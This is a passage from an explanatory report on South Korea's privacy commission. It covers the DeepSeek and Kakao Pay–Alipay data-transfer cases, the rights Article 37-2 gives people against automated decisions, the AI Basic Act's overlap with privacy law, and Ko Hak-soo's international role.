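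The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent and without mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the full text of what users typed into the chatbot. Volcano is an affiliate of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. DeepSeek replied that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance and that it used Volcano's cloud service to improve security and the user interface. The commission answered that neither purpose required the full prompts.

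By the time of the announcement, DeepSeek had already fixed several of the problems:

| Problem | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|
| Prompts sent to Volcano Engine | Blocked new transfers on 10 April |
| No way for users to keep their prompts out of training | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Privacy policy only in Chinese and English, with required details missing | Submitted a Korean version on 28 March |
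| Policy mentioned recording users' typing rhythms | Said it had never done so and removed the passage |
| No check on whether users were under 14 | Added an age check |

Asia Economy dates the end of the prompt transfers to 10 March, but Korea JoongAng Daily and other reports give 10 April. The withdrawal from the app stores stopped new downloads, but existing users could keep using the app. If the April date is right, their prompts may have gone to Volcano for nearly eight weeks after the withdrawal. The commission warned existing users in February not to enter personal information, according to Asia Economy's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

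The number of people affected is uncertain. RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) attributes an estimate of about 1.5 million users to the commission. It also reports about 50,000 daily users over one month, and 50,000 × 30 is exactly 1.5 million. That calculation counts a person who used the app every day as 30 users. The actual number could range from 50,000, if the same people returned daily, to 1.5 million, if nobody used the app on more than one day. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025), a summary of the commission's statement, gives no number of users. It is safer to treat 1.5 million as an upper limit for that month.

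The commission made corrective recommendations where it found clear violations. DeepSeek had to establish a legal basis for transfers abroad, destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Where a violation was less clear, the commission recommended improvements, such as better security and a domestic representative.

DeepSeek accepted the recommendations and returned to the app stores on 28 April. Its new policy disclosed the four foreign recipients and told users they could refuse the transfers. But Asia Economy's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports an official's admission that the commission had not yet verified that Volcano's copies of the prompts had been deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November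 2025, with the corrective measures carried out. The commission presented that result in a competition for good administrative practice, a setting unlikely to test it rigorously.

### The order to destroy Alipay's model

The commission was much stricter in a case it decided on 22 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek's launch. As PIPC (2025) explains in a press release, Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent users' data to Alipay in Singapore without proper consent. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored customers on whether they would have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. Three times in 2018, Kakao Pay sent data for building the model, including account balances and recent payments. From June 2019 to May 2024, it sent data every day, on about 40 million people in total. Many of them used Android phones, so Apple did not need their scores.

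The commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won, about $4.2 million, and Apple 2.4 billion won for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

That order addresses a problem that fines don't solve, since a company might willingly pay a fine if it could keep what it had built. Kakao Pay's penalty comes to about 150 won, or ten US cents, for each person affected. Deleting the data would not have been enough either, because the model had already learned from it. Min notes in IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* that the US Federal Trade Commission has occasionally ordered companies to delete algorithms, while European privacy regulators have focused on the underlying data.

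The remedy would be much harder to use against a language model. Alipay's model had one purpose and was built on data Alipay should never have received. A language model may learn from millions of sources, only a few of them unlawful, and destroying it could do far more damage than the violation seems to warrant. The commission's recommendations to DeepSeek dealt with stored prompts and did not require it to destroy a model.

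Kakao Pay sued, and the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against it in June 2026. According to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026), the court found that users had agreed to identity checks and billing but had not clearly consented to the transfer or the scoring.

### How much force a recommendation has

A company can refuse a corrective recommendation, but if it accepts within ten days, the law treats the recommendation as a corrective order. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report on its progress, and the commission planned at least two checks. According to Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, the commission might have opened a formal investigation if DeepSeek had refused.

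In Italy, by contrast, DeepSeek told the regulator that EU law did not apply to it, and a ban imposed on 30 January 2025 was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, attribute its quicker cooperation in South Korea partly to the commission's record of tough enforcement, and also to market incentives and differences in how the two systems hold companies accountable. Ko also said in March 2025 that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important. If Christakis and Raj are right, the mild procedure worked partly because DeepSeek had reason to fear tougher enforcement if it did not cooperate.

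A recommendation does not punish a company for what it has already done, which weakens the incentive to comply from the start. Suppose complying from the start costs 100 million won, and a company that ignores the law has a one in four chance of being reviewed. If the review only makes it comply, ignoring the law costs 25 million won on average, so waiting is cheaper. To remove that advantage, the company would have to lose another 300 million won when caught, bringing the total to 400 million, a quarter of which is 100 million. DeepSeek did lose ten weeks of Korean downloads and some of its reputation, but a business that stays open during its review might lose very little.

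Companies seem to carry out most of what the commission tells them to do. In May 2026, it reported that organisations had implemented, or submitted plans for, about 95% of 222 measures due in the second half of 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea privacy regulator says follow-up checks show 95% implementation rate* (2026). However, the figure combines recommendations with binding orders and includes plans that may not be carried out.

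In his last week in office, Ko said the commission was considering higher fines for companies with repeated data breaches. Since 11 September 2026, under his successor, Song Kyung-hee, the maximum fine for the most serious or repeated violations has been 10% of revenue, up from 3%, as Shin & Kim explain. The higher maximum gives companies a stronger reason to accept a recommendation, at least where the alternative is a finding of serious misconduct.

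### Foreign and domestic companies

American companies have received some of the commission's largest fines. In 2022, it fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won for using people's activity on other websites and apps to target advertising without consent. In November 2024, it fined Meta another 21.6 billion won for inferring users' religious and political views. In March 2025, after the US government began treating privacy rules as trade barriers, Ko said Korean agencies were identifying the American concerns and would start full discussions in April.

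The Kakao Pay case offers the best available comparison of how Korean and American companies were treated, because Kakao Pay and Apple were involved in the same flow of data. Kakao Pay paid about two and a half times as much as Apple, but their violations were different. Kakao Pay had sent the data without consent, while Apple had failed to disclose Alipay's role. The language model review also covered Naver alongside its American competitors. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a policy of sparing Korean firms, though it doesn't prove equal treatment.

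DeepSeek and Kakao Pay both sent Koreans' data abroad without consent, but only Kakao Pay paid a fine. The length and scale of its violation probably explain much of the difference. Even so, a Korean company could reasonably ask why DeepSeek, a foreign company with so many faults at launch, received only recommendations.

### Advice and enforcement in one agency

A company that asks the commission for advice has to describe its plans to a body that could later fine it. Ko acknowledges that this makes businesses anxious. He says the commission must signal consistently that it will not use what it learns through these procedures against the companies taking part. He adds that the commission gains technical knowledge it needs to make sound decisions.

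This may reassure companies, but it gives the public reason to worry that the commission will investigate less thoroughly than an outsider would. If the commission helped design a service and approved its safeguards, finding that the service harms people would also mean admitting its own mistake. Publishing the reviews would help, since outsiders could then challenge the reasoning.

In the September 2025 interview, Ko called for a "Prevention Bureau" within the commission to reduce companies' legal uncertainty and prevent breaches. This work had been scattered across several departments because of limits on budget and organisation, and he had already complained in 2023 of too few staff and too little money. He pointed to the hacking of SK Telecom, the Korean mobile operator, where a junior employee had reported a vulnerability for years but nobody senior had acted.

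A separate bureau could also keep the people who advise a company apart from those who investigate it, although Ko did not present it as a solution to that conflict. But the same commissioners would still approve the safeguards and rule on any violation.

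## Automated decisions, the AI Basic Act and international governance

The commission can review or fine a company only if it learns of a problem. Article 37-2 of PIPA lets people directly challenge a decision that software has made about them. The article came from a 2021 government bill, before Ko's appointment, and took effect on 15 March 2024. The commission under Ko had to settle the detailed rules and explain them.

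### When someone can refuse an automated decision

Article 37-2 covers fully automated decisions, meaning final decisions a system makes by processing personal data without real human involvement. According to Shin & Kim, a decision by someone with authority who actually considers the case counts as involvement, but a manager's formal sign-off does not. Personalised advertisements and news recommendations are not covered because the reader makes the final choice.

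A person can ask the company for:

- An explanation, covering the result, the main types of personal data behind it, how they affected it, and the procedure. The company can leave out overly technical details, according to Ius Laboris' *New data protection rules in South Korea* (2024), a briefing from a network of employment law firms.
- A review, in which the person comments or supplies more information. The company must consider whether to take this into account and report the outcome.
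- A refusal, if the decision significantly affects the person's rights or duties. The company must then either drop the decision or have a human make it again.

People can't refuse an automated decision if a statute clearly provides for it, or if the company clearly stated beforehand, in a consent form or contract, that software would make it. They can still ask for an explanation or a review. The company can turn down any of these requests for a good reason, such as a danger to somebody else's life or property.

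Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that the Credit Information Act has its own similar rules for credit scoring and takes precedence. Article 37-2 also excludes automated decisions that government agencies make under a 2021 statute. APC, a network of digital-rights groups, notes that this statute lets agencies fully automate any decision that doesn't involve official discretion.

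Suppose an insurer in Busan asks job applicants to record a video interview. An AI system scores the answers from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 70. One applicant scores 64.

| How the company rejected her | What she can ask for |
|---|---|
| The system sent the rejection, and nobody had clearly told her that software would decide | Explanation, review or refusal |
| The system sent the rejection, but the consent form had clearly said that software would decide | Explanation or review |
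| A recruiter approved the system's whole list of rejections without looking at the interviews | The same as if there had been no recruiter |
| A recruiter with the power to pass her watched the interview, considered the score and rejected her | Nothing under Article 37-2 |

If nobody had warned her, the company might explain that the system relied mainly on what she said and how fluently she spoke. She could reply that her internet connection kept dropping, and the company would have to consider this. If she refused the decision, it would have to withdraw the rejection or have a recruiter assess her. The recruiter would be free to agree with the system and reject her again.

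If a recruiter, rather than the software, really makes the decision, the applicant loses even the right to an explanation. The rationale is presumably that a person who can overrule the software already protects her. But a busy recruiter who sees a score of 64 may well defer to it, and the applicant cannot tell how long he spent on her interview.

The company can also prevent refusals without involving a recruiter, by announcing the automated decision in its consent form. Few applicants who want the job will object, and many will not notice. According to Commission figures from 2023, 62.2% of people do not read such notices in detail.

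European regulators read the GDPR as prohibiting fully automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies, whereas PIPA allows them until the person affected objects. Even when a European company relies on the exception for consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention.

The wording of Article 37-2 could also weaken the applicant's case in court. She can refuse only a decision that significantly affects her "right or duty", and the insurer could argue that nobody has a right to be hired. The GDPR avoids this argument by also covering effects that are as serious as legal ones. The commission's guide lists factors to consider, including whether the decision concerns fundamental rights and whether the person can avoid or reverse its effects.

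Most recruitment software screens applicants early on, and people choose among those who remain. The commission's guide treats a rejection by an AI interview as fully automated even if people run the later rounds. But the statute refers to a "completely automated system", so a court might look at the whole hiring process and decide it was not. The commission's reading protects applicants better, but it is unclear how much weight a court would give it. The question affects many people, because 62% of Korean companies with at least 1,000 employees use AI in recruitment, according to a 2023 report by the Human Resources Development Service of Korea.

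### The commission's guidance and Ko's view of the rights

On 17 May 2024, the commission published draft standards for handling these requests. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on PIPC standards for actions by personal information processors*, the draft would have companies suspend a contested decision and weigh the harm to the person against the benefit to the company before refusing a request. The commission adopted its guide on 26 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC Guide on data subject's rights concerning automated decision making*. Under the guide, companies should publish their criteria and procedures on their websites so that people can learn about an automated decision before it affects them.

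The Korea Times' *Gov't to set up guidelines for responsible AI use in hiring* (2024) reported that private companies would not have to follow the commission's guidelines on recruitment. This is correct about the guidelines, but Article 37-2 itself binds private employers.

The March 2024 changes also raised the qualifications for chief privacy officers. Ko called the changes "very important as social safeguards", as quoted in Asia Economy's *Building Privacy Protection Safeguards in AI Development*. He said they should benefit both companies and the public. The right to an explanation is close to the compromise that seemed necessary from his 2020 article with Park, since it gives a rejected applicant something to contest without revealing the whole scoring formula.

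People may not use the right much. Under the older credit law, they asked credit bureaus for explanations 36,224 times between 2018 and mid-2022, according to the National Assembly Research Service. They checked their scores about 3.8 million times in the same period, or roughly 105 times for every request. Most people may have been content with their scores, but those who do not know about the right cannot benefit from it, because it depends on individual requests.

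### Two laws for the same software

The AI Basic Act regulates the same interview system mainly through the company that makes or sells it. It took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) leads its enforcement. The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, according to *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a critique by the American technology think tank ITIF. The statute lists hiring among the areas it covers.

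A company that provides high-impact AI must have plans for managing risks and for explaining the system's results. It must also protect users, arrange human oversight, keep records, and tell users that the product uses high-impact AI. MSIT can confirm whether a system is high-impact, order corrections, and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000).

Whether these duties help the applicant in Busan depends on who counts as a "user". In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park, who wrote the 2020 article on machine learning with Ko, argues that MSIT's detailed rules moved businesses that use AI in their own work from the regulated side to the protected side. On that reading, the software company owes its main duties to the insurer, which is the "user", and the applicant is only an "affected person". Park finds just one provision that protects affected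 persons, the assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights.

| | Article 37-2 of PIPA | AI Basic Act, as Park reads MSIT's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A fully automated decision about someone | An AI system that could seriously affect people |
| Who has the duties | The insurer | The software's developer or distributor |
| Who benefits directly | The applicant | Mainly the insurer |
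| Regulator | PIPC | MSIT |

Park has a stake in the argument, because a proposal he helped draft became the prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act. But he makes a strong point that AI affects people whether or not they have a contract with its supplier. A large insurer can negotiate with its software supplier, while an insurance applicant has no contract with that supplier.

The PIPC has a smaller part in this system. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the AI Basic Act relies on PIPA's rules for personal information, which the commission shapes. If the software company trained its system on recordings of earlier applicants, the commission would ask what legal basis the company had for using them. MSIT would ask how the company manages the system's risks and explains its results. Both might ask why the system gives some groups lower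 scores.

KLRI warns that the two laws' requirements may conflict and that their regulators may compete. 홍 (2025), in *Constitutional Review on the Establishment of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, also describes agencies disputing jurisdiction when they should be cooperating. Because of the overlap, the software company could face two risk assessments and two inspections of the same product. Park thinks a general AI law is especially prone to such duplication, because the harm AI does often can't be separated from the ordinary harms that other laws already cover. He also reports that Korean start-ups find the Act burdensome and are poorly prepared for it.

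In its December 2025 study, KLRI proposed that PIPA apply first wherever personal data is involved, with joint guidelines and closer cooperation between the agencies. This would settle disputes over legal bases for training. It would help less with a biased interview system, since the bias may come from personal data, the model's design or the way the insurer uses the scores. Most systems that make decisions about people use personal data, so the proposal could give the commission priority over much of what MSIT now supervises.

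In November 2023, Ko claimed a leading role for the commission on AI data, citing its "unrivaled position in Asia" to direct national strategy in that area, as quoted by Jie (2023) in *South Korea strives to set global standards for data protection*. His claim supports a strong role for the commission on training data, but does not settle who should decide when a case also concerns the system's safety or accuracy.

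The best argument for a separate privacy regulator is that MSIT also promotes the AI industry, which gives it a reason to be lenient with Korean AI companies. In *AI Governance and Information Rights*, an interview for the German political foundation Heinrich Böll Stiftung, Jang Yeo-kyung says that the ministry dominates AI policy and runs the presidential AI committee almost entirely. She adds that the ministry and its agencies review assessments of AI's effects on basic rights in private, without consulting the National Human Rights Commission.

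ITIF, which wants lighter regulation, also objects to centralised control, arguing that one central body cannot match the expertise of ministries that specialise in medicine, finance or transport. The same reasoning favours leaving privacy to the PIPC. The commission has some of MSIT's conflict, since Ko and Song both wanted it to help companies use data, but at least the main purpose of its statute is to protect people.

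### Data transfers with the European Union

An independent privacy regulator also matters for trade. Before the European Commission lets personal data flow freely to another country, it has to consider whether an independent authority there enforces privacy law. It approved South Korea in December 2021, after the 2020 reform created the new PIPC. If the South Korean government moved privacy enforcement into an industry ministry, the Commission would have good reason to review that decision.

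The 2021 approval covered only data coming from Europe. Korean organisations still generally needed consent or another specific basis to send data there. In his July 2024 AmCham talk, Ko described Seoul National University Hospital's difficulty in sharing a cloud system with foreign research institutions, and said such sharing would require a change in the law. He expected talks with the EU to conclude that November and allow data to flow, according to Asia Economy's *Committee Chair Go Hak-su*. He was also exploring arrangements with Britain, Japan and California.

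The EU talks took longer than he expected. In September 2025 the PIPC recognised EU privacy protection as equivalent to Korea's, which allowed data to flow in both directions without separate consent for each transfer. This partly addressed the criticism of consent-based transfers that Ko and his co-authors had made in 2016. Recognition requires the commission to examine the other legal system, but its judgement may become outdated as that system changes.

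### The Global Privacy Assembly and the United Nations

The recognition came in the same month that the PIPC hosted the Global Privacy Assembly's annual meeting in Seoul. The assembly is a forum for privacy regulators and had 137 member organisations from 89 countries in 2023. That year it unanimously chose South Korea as the 2025 host. Ko, who served on the assembly's executive committee, told Jie that the meeting would raise awareness of AI and privacy in Korea and show the commission's work to a wider audience. The PIPC announced on 9 September that the theme would be AI in daily life.

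The members adopted resolutions on using personal data to train AI models and on meaningful human oversight of AI decisions. The second addresses problems such as a recruiter approving a list of rejections without looking at it. The resolutions are not binding, so they help a job applicant only if her country's regulator or legislature acts on them.

Smaller groups of regulators have also made joint statements. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the PIPC signed one with its counterparts in Australia, France, Ireland and Britain, and others joined in Seoul. The signatories promised to work towards a shared understanding of when companies may lawfully train AI on personal data, and to reduce legal uncertainty. Ko had argued for the same things in Korea, but the other regulators had their own reasons to sign.

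Ko joined the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 as one of 39 members. In his interview with Jie the following month, he said that South Korea needed a different approach from the EU and the United States, partly because it had its own large technology companies, such as Naver and Kakao. He also said the commission was willing to reflect industry's views more than the EU did.

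Before the UN body met in Singapore in May 2024, Ko noted wide interest in how representative and binding its final report would be. He said he would steer the discussion towards South Korea's national interests, according to Asia Economy's *Koh Hak-soo, Personal Information Protection Commission Chair, Attends UN Meeting*. This was an odd aim to announce, since members served in a personal capacity, not for their governments.

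The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a fund to help countries that lack AI resources, and a global framework for AI data. It did not propose an agency with power to enforce rules. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The data framework is closest to Ko's field, but the report does not attribute its recommendations to individual members, so it does not show whether Ko influenced them.

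### What Ko has said about safety and AI agents

Ko told Asia Economy in September 2025 that "safety" was still a somewhat broad term, and that as AI developed and reached the market, people would need to be more specific about which aspects of it required attention. He did not offer a definition of his own. For the interview system, for example, "safety" could mean that nobody can steal the recordings, that the scores predict how well people do the job, or that the system treats women fairly. Each needs a different test, and a company could do well on one and badly on another.

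The dangers he discussed in that interview were mainly data breaches and hacking, and he did not mention catastrophic risks, such as AI that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. This focus is natural for a departing privacy regulator, and one newspaper interview is weak evidence of his views on larger risks. The International Bar Association billed his keynote of 12 November 2026 as a survey of "the sovereign AI landscape" in Washington, Beijing and the rest of Asia, which suggests a talk about national strategies.

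Ko was more definite about AI agents, which carry out tasks for people as well as answering questions. He predicted that they would arrive in large numbers in early 2026 and raise complex privacy issues. He gave no examples, but one could arise under Article 37-2. The commission excludes recommendations from the article because the customer makes the final choice. But a customer's agent might compare insurance policies, send her medical history to three insurers and buy the cheapest cover. Software would then have made the final choice, though on her behalf and perhaps with her consent. If she later wanted an explanation, it would be unclear whether she should ask the company that built the agent or the insurer whose system set the price.
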